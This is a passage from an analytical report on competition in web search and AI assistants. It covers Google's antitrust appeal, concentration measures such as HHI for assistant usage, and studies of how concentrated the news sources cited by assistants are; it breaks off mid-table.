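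Both sides appealed. Google filed first, in January 2026, and the appeals court usually takes about a year after filing, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). Google maintains that it won "fair and square" and that Apple and Mozilla chose it because it gave their users the best experience, MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. The Justice Department wants the payment ban that Mehta refused, arguing that without it, Google could use its monopoly profits to hold back AI rivals. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled one when the government filed its brief on October 21, so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

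### Europe, Russia, Turkey and South Korea

A choice screen is a menu for picking a search engine. In April 2019, Europe's first version for Android phones began appearing when people opened Google's app store after an update. It offered five search apps and five browsers, which people could install alongside those already on the phone, according to the online appendix to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo. In a later version, search companies had to pay for a place on the menu.

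Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the European measures cut Google's market share by less than 1 percentage point. In Russia and Turkey, where the authorities also intervened against Google's defaults, it fell by more than 10 points. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimates were less than 2 points for Europe, 7 for Russia and 12 for Turkey. The exact sizes therefore depend on the method, but the effect in Europe is by far the smallest in both versions. The researchers attribute the differences between places to the design of each measure, how many people it reached and local market conditions.

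The experiment with Bing suggests that familiarity with the alternatives might be one of those conditions. In August 2017 Chrome began asking Android users in Russia to choose between Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a Russian search engine. Yandex already had about 50 percent of the Russian market, a few points more than Google, according to Fortune's *Google Is Suggesting Other Search Engines for Russian Android Users* (2017). Many Russians knew both Google and Yandex well, and Yandex, Google's only large rival there, probably gained most of what Google lost. Most Europeans had little experience with the alternatives on their menu, much like the Americans in the Active Choice group. Mehta cited Europe's results when he rejected choice screens for the United States.

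In South Korea, by contrast, the local company Naver opened its search engine in 1999 and became the market leader while there were still few web pages in Korean. Naver made up for the shortage by hosting its own material, including blogs, discussion groups and a popular service where people answer each other's questions. It also kept much of this material out of Google's index. A better ranking algorithm was of little use to Google without the pages that Koreans wanted.

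### Which causes carry over to assistants

Of the practices in web search, paid defaults carry over most directly to AI assistants. Apple began building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024. Google has agreements with Samsung and Motorola to distribute or promote Gemini. Motorola also agreed to install an app from Perplexity, a smaller AI company, on its new phones, though not on the home screen. Under Mehta's order, a phone can carry several assistants, but only one opens when the owner presses the assistant button, and Google can pay for that one to be Gemini.

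Inattention probably carries over to assistants too. Some assistants also remember earlier conversations, which may discourage switching in a way that search engines did not. If the shop owner has spent a year telling ChatGPT about her building and her tenant, she would have to explain it all again to Gemini. But unfamiliarity with rivals is less of a barrier than it was in search, since Pew's figures for each brand show that many chatbot users have already tried several.

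It's harder to say how much assistants learn from their users. Search companies can see which links people open, but a closed chat may mean that the user found an answer, gave up or believed something false. Still, assistants often search the web before they answer, so Google's advantage in click data from search can help its Gemini app. The court found that OpenAI once asked Google for search results and that Google declined. The Gemini app can use parts of Google's search system that outside customers can't.

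Training a leading model is very expensive, as building a search index was, but investors have been far more willing to pay for it. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, and by then newcomers such as xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had built competitive models. Perplexity avoids most of the cost by adapting models that other companies have trained. Funding for new models could become harder to raise if investors lose patience.

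Witnesses told the court that the leading AI companies kept overtaking each other and that nobody stayed far ahead for long. If that continues, no assistant will have the kind of lead in quality that Google seems to have had over its early rivals. Defaults and habit may then matter more, because people have less reason to change a setting when the alternatives are about equally good.

A forecast based on search would still be weak. The causes operated at the same time and strengthened each other. Better results brought in users, their searches produced clicks and advertising revenue, and the revenue paid for defaults. The American record alone can't show whether Google would have reached 90 percent without one of these causes. Russia and South Korea had the same technology available and had different outcomes, so a 90 percent share wasn't inevitable. People also choose search as the comparison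 partly because it became so concentrated, which biases the forecast toward concentration.

Timing also weakens the comparison with search. Google was already seven years old when it worried about losing Safari to Yahoo, while ChatGPT turned four in November 2026. Early leaders in search, such as AltaVista and Yahoo, lost their lead. The history of search is therefore better evidence that a market like this can become concentrated than that today's leading assistant will dominate it.

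## Whether assistant use is concentrating on a few companies

Measured by monthly users, ChatGPT's lead over other assistants is much smaller than Google's lead in search. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent, according to Sensor Tower estimates in eMarketer's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution*. The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* reports that every other assistant had less than 5 percent.

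The HHI for assistants is roughly 3,030 to 3,100, or a little over three effective companies. The squares of the three leading shares (2,153, 767 and 106) add up to 3,026. The other assistants hold 15.6 percent, which adds almost nothing if dozens of small assistants split it and about 75 points if three of them have nearly 5 percent each. The total is well above the American threshold of 1,800, but search is more concentrated still, with only about 1.2 effective companies.

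### People who count twice

Sensor Tower calculates each assistant's percentage share from a total that counts a person once for each assistant they use. The American Bazaar reports the user counts behind these shares, such as 662 million for Gemini. Dividing each count by its share gives about 2.4 billion, which must be the sum of all the assistants' users.

Suppose 100 landlords all use only ChatGPT, so its share is 100 percent. Then 50 of them also start using Gemini. If landlords who use both are counted twice, ChatGPT now has 100 of 150 users, or 67 percent, and the HHI has fallen from 10,000 to about 5,560. But nobody has left ChatGPT, and half the landlords still use no other assistant.

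Part of ChatGPT's decline in share may have happened this way. eMarketer reports that its share had been falling since September 2025 and first dropped below 50 percent in March 2026, but its number of users kept growing.

### ChatGPT's share of web visits

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) has newer figures on visits to the websites of seven assistants, based on estimates from Similarweb. The HHI in the table includes all seven.

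| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 6,040 | 1.7 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 5,580 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3,840 | 2.6 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 | 2.5 |

Concentration fell mostly between October 2025 and April 2026 and has since stopped falling. ChatGPT's share reached a low of 53.7 percent in May and then recovered slightly, while Gemini's has fallen every month since June. ChatGPT's visits stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026, so it lost share because its rivals grew.

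Shares differ widely between countries. In September 2026 ChatGPT had 68.2 percent of visits in Britain, where the effective number was 2.0. In Italy Gemini led ChatGPT by 44.8 percent to 43.5, and the effective number was 2.5. The data leave out Meta AI, which people mostly use inside Meta's other apps, and Chinese assistants such as Doubao. Including them would lower every share in the table.

### Sessions, time and referrals

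Website visits leave out app use, and monthly user counts don't measure how often people come back. Graphite, a marketing agency, combined website visits and app sessions for six assistants and estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of the total in September 2026 and that no rival had 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions Across Six AI* (2026). That gives an HHI of about 6,700 and an effective number of 1.5, the same as for American search engines in 2009.

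The true figure for sessions may be somewhat lower. Similarweb, which supplied the data, ends a website visit only after 30 minutes without activity, but it has no such rule for apps, so checking an app three times in half an hour could count as three sessions. The data also undercount Gemini, since much of its use is through Android, the Google app and Google's office programs, according to Momentic.

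Measuring time spent also accounts for frequent use. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek took up nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in early 2026. DeepSeek is in this top three instead of Claude, whose users are more often on the web.

Sensor Tower's announcement doesn't divide the 90 percent among the three, but its other figures can be used to estimate a rough split of time between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) puts monthly use at about 215 minutes per person for ChatGPT, 100 for Gemini and 120 for Claude. Multiplying these by the user counts gives ChatGPT 71 percent of the three assistants' combined time, Gemini 20 percent and Claude 9 percent.

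*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that 85.7 percent of survey respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4 percent had used Gemini. But 58.2 percent named ChatGPT as their main assistant, and only 25.4 percent named Gemini.

Referrals, or visits that assistants send to other websites, are the least stable measure. Statcounter (2026) counts them on sites that use its tracking code and put ChatGPT's share at 78 percent in March. Momentic reports that Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT then fell from 80 percent in September to 52 percent in October, while ChatGPT's share of visits changed by less than a point. If that many people had switched assistants, the share of visits would have changed too. More likely, an assistant changed how it links to other sites or Statcounter's counting changed. *AI Market Pulse*, from the marketing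 software company BrightEdge, put ChatGPT's share of AI referrals at 96.3 percent for September.

Design changes can affect referrals. In May 2026, ChatGPT began turning brand names in its answers into links. Within weeks, the share of its referrals that went to a site's homepage rose from 26–29 percent to more than 60 percent, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026).

| Measure | ChatGPT's share | HHI | Effective number |
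|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46% | 3,030–3,100 | 3.2–3.3 |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 57% | 3,970 | 2.5 |
| Main assistant, 2026 survey | 58% | 4,030–4,300 | 2.3–2.5 |
| Time spent, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude only | 71% | 5,500 | 1.8 |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | 81% | 6,600–6,700 | 1.5 |
| Referrals on Statcounter's sites, September 2026 | 80% | 6,500–6,900 | 1.5 |
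| Referrals on Statcounter's sites, October 2026 | 52% | 3,730 | 2.7 |

News reports most often quote monthly user counts, which make the market look least concentrated. These counts measure reach, but share of attention matters more for influence. Sessions, time spent and choice of main assistant are closer to measuring attention, and ChatGPT is further ahead on all three.

### Counting Google as one company

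All these figures count Gemini as a separate product, but Google also runs the leading search engine and generates the AI Overviews that appear in it. A publisher in a dispute with Google, or a reader who worries about Google's political leanings, has reason to count all three together.

Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* counts search engine and assistant use together for the last quarter of 2025, and tries to leave out requests unrelated to search, such as rewriting an email. Research by OpenAI and Harvard had classified about 52 percent of ChatGPT messages as "asking", so Graphite counted roughly that share of each assistant's sessions.

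Google had 71 percent of this wider market, including Gemini, and ChatGPT had 20 percent. The HHI is about 5,500, equivalent to a market with 1.8 companies of equal size. In the United States, Google had 75 percent and ChatGPT 12 percent. ChatGPT leads among assistants, but Google's share of the wider market is more than three times as large. Google's share was 89 percent in 2023, so ChatGPT has made this market less concentrated.

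The estimate is rough because Gemini's users may ask for different things from ChatGPT's, and a session can contain one question or thirty. Graphite sells marketing services for both search and AI, and its chief executive discloses a financial interest in showing that both are large and growing. In November 2026 Graphite dropped its comparison with search engines from its updated report because it could no longer make the comparison reliably, according to *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026).

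OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, as Southern reports in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (2026). If they were the only two companies, Google would have 83 percent of these queries, and the HHI would be about 7,200. But OpenAI counts only questions for which ChatGPT searches the web, not those it answers from the model alone.

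If we count only AI-written answers, Google shows about two AI Overviews for every search-like question ChatGPT answers. Google shows AI Overviews on nearly four in ten American searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, and people make five Google searches for every search-like question they ask ChatGPT. At Britain's lower rate of 30 percent, the ratio would be one and a half to one. Neither figure includes Gemini.

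Counting the questions that ChatGPT answers without searching probably wouldn't have put it ahead of Google, at least in late 2025. Graphite cites 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in October 2025, of which about 1.3 billion would be "asking". Google handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. Even if only 30 percent of them showed an AI Overview, that would be about 4 billion overviews a day. Google may already write more answers than OpenAI does, although people often scroll past an AI Overview and rarely ignore an answer they asked ChatGPT for.

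The Next Web also reports that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google, so nearly all of them have added ChatGPT without giving up Google.

### Whether new models take users from rivals

In a winner-take-all market, one company gains at its rivals' expense until hardly any are left. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues looked for this pattern in Sensor Tower's worldwide app data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. The data cover downloads, daily and monthly users, and spending through the app stores.

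Cohen and colleagues picked 15 major launches and compared the 30 days before each one with the 30 days after. The total number of daily users rose every time, by an average of 13.7 percent. ChatGPT gained users after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Claude gained users after OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. The researchers conclude that the "winner-takes-all" description of the market appears to be wrong, at least for now.

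The growth after launches is weak evidence that the launches caused it. The market tripled during the 31-month study, an average increase of about 3.6 percent a month, so growth would be expected after a launch even if the launch had no effect. Growth was also uneven. In early 2025 ChatGPT was gaining 1.2 million daily users every day, so any launch in those months would have coincided with rapid growth. Some launches were so close together that the same growth counts toward more than one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say their method can't establish cause.

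Even if launches did cause the growth, one company could have received most of it, so changes in market share are better evidence of concentration. The market became less concentrated over the study, as ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89 to about 79 percent. But at 79 percent, the effective number of companies was still only about 1.6.

Data from another firm, Apptopia, show a much bigger change, with ChatGPT's share of the app market falling from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). Nolan doesn't explain how Apptopia defines the market, so it isn't clear why its January 2026 figure is so much lower than Sensor Tower's from a month earlier.

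Cohen and colleagues warn that rivals may stop growing together once the market slows. The market did slow in 2026, at least on the web, where combined visits to the seven assistants in Momentic's data stayed between 9.8 and 10.4 billion a month from March to September. Assistants also came much closer to gaining visits only when their rivals lost them. Between May and October, ChatGPT gained 483 million monthly visits and Claude gained 301 million, while the other five all lost visits, with Gemini losing 266 million.

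The study's description of Claude as a small "premium niche" also became outdated quickly. Claude had about 0.5 percent of daily app users in December 2025 and nearly 12 percent of web visits by October 2026. These are different measures, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Two of the four authors work at McGill University, one at the University of Maryland and one at the University of Southern California. They list only university posts, but the paper is on the website of Charles River Associates, a consultancy. A finding that no company is taking over the market could help an AI company in a competition case, so the argument should be checked carefully, though not rejected for that reason.

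### How many people use more than one assistant

Multihoming means using several competing providers for the same purpose. If it is common, a company has less power over its users because they already use an alternative.

Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) implies that at least 19 percent of US adults, or about two in five chatbot users, use both ChatGPT and Gemini. In its figures from February 2026, the shares for the two add up to 68 percent of adults, but only 49 percent use any chatbot. Some of the people who use both may open the second one only a few times a year.

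By the same reasoning, at least 63 percent of respondents in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy* used both ChatGPT and Gemini within a month. This survey seems to have reached mostly people who already use assistants, since its figure for ChatGPT use is almost twice Pew's. Apptopia (2026) estimates that only about 20 percent of AI users use at least two apps, but this estimate would miss somebody who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Gemini in a browser.

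Smaller assistants add little to these choices. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic published on the OECD's AI site, found that people who visit other chatbots almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well.

People who use several assistants don't necessarily compare their answers. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant who pastes ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asks for supporting evidence, and takes the result back to ChatGPT. Another had ChatGPT write an essay and Claude polish the style. Only the first uses a second assistant to check facts. Similarly, a person who uses ChatGPT for questions and Claude for code gets all her information from ChatGPT. Counting everyone who uses several assistants therefore overstates how many people are protected against mistakes.

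Using several assistants can also be a sign that someone is about to switch. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed mostly tech-savvy users, who typically kept two or three assistants. Among the 45 who used Claude, those who used more assistants were less satisfied with it. The study suggests that some of them were still looking for a better one. Of 14 people who had made Claude their main assistant, 11 had come from ChatGPT. These are small numbers from an unusual group, but they show that people change their main assistant.

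### Bundling, memory and money

Market pressures seem more likely to leave a few large companies than one. Bundling, or building an assistant into products people already use, helps several large companies at once. Besides Meta AI, Grok and Gemini on Android, eMarketer lists Gemini in Gmail and Chrome, and Copilot in Windows and Microsoft's office programs, while ChatGPT has no comparable bundling.

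So far, bundling has done more to get people to try an assistant than to make them use it regularly. Cohen and colleagues found that 43.5 percent of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it on a given day in December 2025, compared with 17 percent for Gemini. Microsoft's products are on most office desks, yet Copilot's website gets less than 1 percent of visits to the seven assistants. The site's American traffic roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, but about two thirds of those visitors left after one page. Momentic thinks another Microsoft product was probably sending them there. These figures exclude Copilot's use inside Windows and office programs.

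Bundling works better when people don't have to do anything. Similarweb found that AI Overviews, which appear automatically, have kept spreading, while use of AI Mode, which people have to choose, levelled off and then began to decline. Automatic bundling favors Google more than any other company, which is another reason to count its search and Gemini together.

Stored memory keeps people with the assistant they already use, and Cohen and colleagues expect this effect to grow. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* stayed with Gemini for questions about his hobby because it knew he was "crazy about birds", and he thought it would take a day to teach Claude the same thing. Since ChatGPT has the most frequent users, it probably gains most from this.

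But memory didn't stop many people from leaving ChatGPT in March 2026. After OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon and Anthropic declined one, Americans' uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at about three times the usual rate, according to Huang. For five days Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT. The effect on referrals was brief. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low as AI chatbot referral market continues to* (2026) describes Claude's spike as cooling in April. But visits to Claude's website rose from 290 million in February to 614 million in March and reached 1.25 billion in October, although new models probably brought in many of the later visitors. People with little stored in ChatGPT may have been the first to leave, so the episode is weaker evidence about those who have used it every day for years.

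The cost of leading models favors companies with other income. Cohen and colleagues estimate that Gemini's app earned about 60 cents per user in a year, compared with roughly $9 for ChatGPT and $28 for Claude. Google can afford to earn so little because Gemini helps protect its advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic have to make money from AI itself, so if investors lost patience, Google would be better able to wait, even though ChatGPT currently leads.

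Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, work against concentration because they let a company offer an assistant without training a model. Momentic reports that the list price for generating text with one such model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, is about a third of that for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, DeepSeek's own assistant receives only 3.5 percent of worldwide web visits to AI assistants, almost half of them from China. Perplexity, which relies on other companies' models, lost 60 percent of its web visits in the year to October 2026.

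## How many different sources reach the user through an assistant

A choice of assistants protects people less if all the assistants rely on the same few outlets, as in Ashford, the imaginary town where five assistants drew on one landlords' guide. Studies of real assistants disagree about how narrow their sources are, in large part because the researchers counted different things. By one count, visits from assistants are up to eight times as concentrated as visits from ordinary search, and by another there is almost no difference.

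Suppose the shop owner asks ChatGPT who has to pay for her tenant's broken boiler. ChatGPT reads six web pages and links to three of them, and she opens one. A researcher could count six sources that shaped the answer, three that it cites or one that she opened. Text from the model's training may also have shaped the answer, but she has no way to count those sources.

### Sources the reader never sees

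Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. For stories from before the end of a model's training, 74 percent of the answers showed at least some knowledge of the story, and 92 percent of those answers gave no source. Accuracy fell sharply for events after the end of training, so the knowledge almost certainly came from training text. Nobody can tell from the answers whether that text was a newspaper report, a news agency's copy or a Wikipedia article.

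Web search makes some of the sources visible. Bridgman and Owen asked four assistants about 140 recent articles with search switched on. Of the answers, 52 percent linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text, where users would see it without clicking. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the assistants named it in 74 to 97 percent of answers, so they can credit outlets much more often than they do by default.

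Assistants also read pages that they don't cite. ChatGPT consulted Wikipedia for 32 percent of one set of answers but cited it in only 3.5 percent, according to figures from a French opinion on AI agents reported by PPC Land. A researcher who counted only citations would miss most of Wikipedia's role in those answers.

### Where assistants send people

Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, measured clicks using monthly estimates of visits to 8,082 news and media sites from January 2022 to December 2025, broken down by where the visitors came from. The sites include newspapers and broadcasters, but also academic journals, foundations and other organizations. Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates publishers, supplied scores for each site's factual reporting and political slant.

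Visits from ordinary search had an HHI of 57 in 2025. Among the five assistants, the HHI ranged from 166 for Grok to 475 for Perplexity. These scores are equivalent to visits split evenly among 175 sites for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity. All the scores are far below the American threshold of 1,800 because the calculation puts thousands of sites in one market, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

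Search and assistants each sent roughly 95 percent of their visits to the largest fifth of sites, so the extra concentration mostly reflects which large sites people reach. They also send people to different kinds of sites.

| Share of visits going to | From ordinary search | From the five assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 23.6% | 6–13% |
| Organizations and foundations | 10.9% | 22–34% |
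| Academic journals | 1.7% | 10–16% |
| Sites with high or very high factual ratings | 55.3% | 61.5–70.9% |
| Politically centrist sites | 31.2% | 53–66% |

On Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, where 0 is the most factual and 10 the least, the average visit from search led to a site with a score of 2.50. The averages for the five assistants ranged from 1.68 to 2.18. Perplexity had the best score and its visits were the most concentrated, while Grok had the worst score and spread its visitors most widely.

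Some of this gain in quality may come from differences in what people ask, rather than from how assistants choose sources. People may, for example, ask Perplexity for medical studies but use Google to find football results. Assistant users would then visit journals more often even if both tools picked equally good pages for every question. The traffic estimates don't record what people asked, so they can't show how much of the gain this explains.

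### Publishers that block assistants

A publisher can block an assistant's crawler by naming it in robots.txt, a text file on the publisher's website that lists what automated visitors may read. The main AI companies have promised to obey these files. Zhou and colleagues recovered old copies of the files from web archives to see which sites blocked which assistants and when. They counted only blocks that affect searching and answering, not those that apply solely to training.

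By December 2025, 3,224 of the 8,082 sites had blocked at least one assistant at some point. ChatGPT had 2,613 blocks and Perplexity 2,331, compared with 484 for Claude and 271 for Grok. Gemini had the most, 2,871, but nearly all came from a single Google setting that covers both training and answers.

The sites that block assistants tend to be more factual than average. Just over half of all the sites had high or very high factual ratings, compared with 85 to 97 percent of the blockers, depending on the assistant. Newspapers made up a quarter of all the sites but 47 to 96 percent of the blockers. Few low-rated or politically extreme sites blocked anything. As a result, the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual on average and leaned further to the right.

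Blocking also reduces visits to a publisher's site. Zhou and colleagues could measure this only for Perplexity, because it had the longest record. They compared sites that blocked Perplexity with sites that did not, before and after the blocks, and found that blocking cut visits from Perplexity by 46 to 48 percent. Visits to the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so the blocks probably caused the drop.

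One possible reason that half the visits survived is that pages can reach an assistant by other routes. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* that Perplexity kept citing the BBC although the BBC blocked its crawler. The infrastructure company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt but works with outside crawling companies, and that it had changed its agreements with them.

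The lost visits seem to go mainly to other large publishers. When the share of similar-sized sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, a site that still allowed it got about 52 percent more visits from it. The same rise among sites with similar factual ratings brought 17 percent more visits, and among sites with similar politics only 4 percent. Nearly all of the size effect came from the biggest sites, so a careful small newspaper gains almost nothing when a national one blocks Perplexity.

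The 52 percent figure is probably too high. Perplexity was growing during these years, and large sites began to receive visits from it while many small ones still had none. The statistical model accounts for growth that affects all sites equally, but not for faster growth at large sites, whose peers were also blocking the most. Zhou and colleagues checked their result by shuffling the sites' characteristics, and the effect of size vanished. But shuffling would also have removed any link between size and growth, so the check doesn't rule out this explanation.

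The HHI of Perplexity's visits rose from about 260 when it launched to about 590 at the end of 2025. Blocking doesn't explain most of this rise, because the sites still open to Perplexity became only slightly more concentrated. The rest must come from which pages Perplexity selects or which ones its users want.

A publisher that blocks an assistant may lose visits without keeping its reporting out of the answers. Bridgman and Owen found that assistants covered the distinctive content of 64 percent of paywalled articles and 70 percent of free ones. Usually another site had published the same facts for free. The original newspaper's reporting then shapes the answer, but the newspaper doesn't get a citation or a click.

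### Which outlets assistants cite

For each country, Carragher divided the HHI of AI citations to news outlets by the HHI of all visits to the same outlets. The citation counts come from the marketing software company Ahrefs, which records the sites that five AI systems cite when they answer common Google questions. Of the 77 countries in the study, 76 had enough citations for this comparison.

| System | Citations compared with visits (median country) | Countries where citations are more concentrated |
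|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 times as concentrated | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 |
| AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 |

Grouping outlets by owner narrows the range to between 1.11 and 1.79 times. The increase is proportionally larger in countries where many owners share the audience, so assistants reduce choice most in those countries.

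The outlet that assistants cite most is also the most visited in only 21 of the 76 countries, so popularity alone doesn't determine which outlets they cite. Different assistants' rankings of outlets correlate at 0.65, which is more than popularity alone would explain. An assistant's ranking typically correlates at 0.51 with the ranking by visits, so if popularity were all that two assistants' rankings had in common, they would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26.

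The language of a question can also change which news outlets an assistant cites. The Ahrefs questions are mostly in English, and the answers to them show no preference for state-controlled media. Carragher then used questions that people had asked AI search systems, about 40 percent of them in languages other than English. When people asked in a country's national language, 16.7 percent of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0 percent when they asked in English.

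This comes mainly from Russia and China, which supply well over half of the national-language citations. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English did, and questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. Even so, the systems cited Russian state outlets somewhat less than their share of visits would predict, and commercial outlets of similar size even less. In Hungary, none of the 55 citations were to state-controlled media. The evidence therefore supports a warning about Russian and Mandarin better than it supports a general rule.

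### If every search went through AI Overviews

Carragher also estimated that if all unpaid search traffic in the United States passed through AI Overviews, the HHI of news owners would rise by 33 percent, equivalent to losing a quarter of the effective number of owners. By comparison, Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised the HHI by 9.9 percent. In the median country, moving all search to AI Overviews would raise the HHI by 26 percent.

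The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- AI Overviews handle almost no news traffic at the start and all search traffic at the end;
- people visit outlets in proportion to how often AI Overviews cite them, wherever the link appears in the answer;
- the number of visits from search stays the same;
- the outlets cited in answers to Ahrefs's questions are typical of all searches, including those for a newspaper's name.

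None of these is quite true. Google already shows summaries for many American searches, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment the summaries reduced clicks instead of moving them all elsewhere. People who type "New York Times" into Google will mostly still go to the *New York Times*. Carragher presents the figure as an indication of scale and says that only data over time can show whether visits follow citations. A rise of a third is also hard to interpret without the starting point, because it could mean an HHI rising from 600 to 800 or from 1,500 to 2,000.

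### British news without the BBC

*Revealed* (2026), a statement from the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), shows how much the choice of assistant can matter. IPPR researchers put 100 news questions to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and analyzed more than 2,500 links. Tobitt reports which outlet each tool cited most.

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Share of the tool's news links |
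|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews | BBC | 41% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% |
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% |

ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58 percent of its answers, the Telegraph in 4 percent and the Daily Mail in none. The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, didn't appear in answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. The BBC had tried to block AI companies, while the Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The agreement can't be the whole explanation, since Google's Gemini cited the Guardian even more.

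A low concentration score doesn't guarantee that an assistant includes the important sources. Of the four assistants, ChatGPT gave its top outlet the smallest share, but it left out the outlet that most British people use.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen calculated an HHI for each AI tool from its ten most-cited news brands and compared the results with 2017 British data on how people reached news online, whether directly or through search, social media and news aggregators. The AI tools were far more concentrated than any of those routes. The top outlet's share alone gives AI Overviews an HHI of at least 1,681 and ChatGPT one of at least 729.

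Nielsen warns that the figures aren't directly comparable. The 2017 figures mostly come from tracking which sites people visited, while the AI figures come from researchers' prompts. There were only 100 prompts, another AI model wrote them, and Google answered 61 of them with an AI Overview. The difference is smaller when AI Overviews are compared with today's visits to news sites, since the BBC got 41 percent of their news links and 40 percent of visits in Carragher's data. AI Overviews seem to have reproduced the BBC's existing dominance, while ChatGPT replaced the BBC with the Guardian as the dominant source.

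### Rarer websites and local news

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) looked beyond news and studied Google's AI Overviews using real search queries on health, shopping, technology and other subjects. They ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. Compared with ordinary Google results, AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most popular websites and less often to rarer ones.

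The content was also narrower. Aral and colleagues compared the wording of AI Overviews with that of ordinary results and found that the AI Overviews were less varied in every subject. To check whether Google's uniform writing style explained this, they had a model rewrite a quarter of the texts in one style, and the difference remained. They also found that only 50 percent of AI Overviews about Covid gave references, compared with 92 percent of those on other topics.

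Aral and colleagues' findings on source quality contradict those of Zhou and colleagues. Aral's team found fewer links to highly credible sources in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, and more links to sources with low credibility. Both teams used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the rating system can't explain the difference. But Aral's team studied the links that Google displays, while Zhou's team studied the links that people opened in five other products. Perplexity may select better sources than AI Overviews do, or its users may skip the worst links.

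For local news, the variety of sources depends on who is asking. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned 1,901 news events from nine countries into questions and sent them to three search engines and four language models, varying the language and the user's apparent location. They measured variety by how often different answers drew on the same outlets, expressed as an effective number of outlets. A score of 24 means that answers overlapped as much as if each had drawn at random from 24 equally used outlets.

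| System | Local person asking in the local language | American asking in English |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 54 | 87 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 83 |
| Google | 24 | 80 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 33 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 12 |

Americans who asked about events in one of these countries got a wider range of outlets from every search engine than from any model. Results for local users were mixed. Someone in Peru who switched from Google to Grok would probably see more outlets, because Google's results for local users were narrow.

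Search engines took 41.3 percent of their news sources from the country where the event happened, and the share was between 3.6 and 11.6 percentage points lower for every model. A Peruvian who asks a model about a strike in Lima is therefore more likely to read a foreign outlet's account of it than if they had used a search engine.

These are old models, and the events date from April and May 2025. GPT-4o mini may also look worse than it was, because Kerche and colleagues could see every page that the other models retrieved but only the pages that GPT-4o mini cited.

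### Why the results conflict

The table brings together the main comparisons, along with the study by Gholami and colleagues of what people did after using an assistant.

| What the researchers counted | What they compared it with | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from five assistants to news and media sites | Visits from ordinary search | 3 to 8 times as concentrated |
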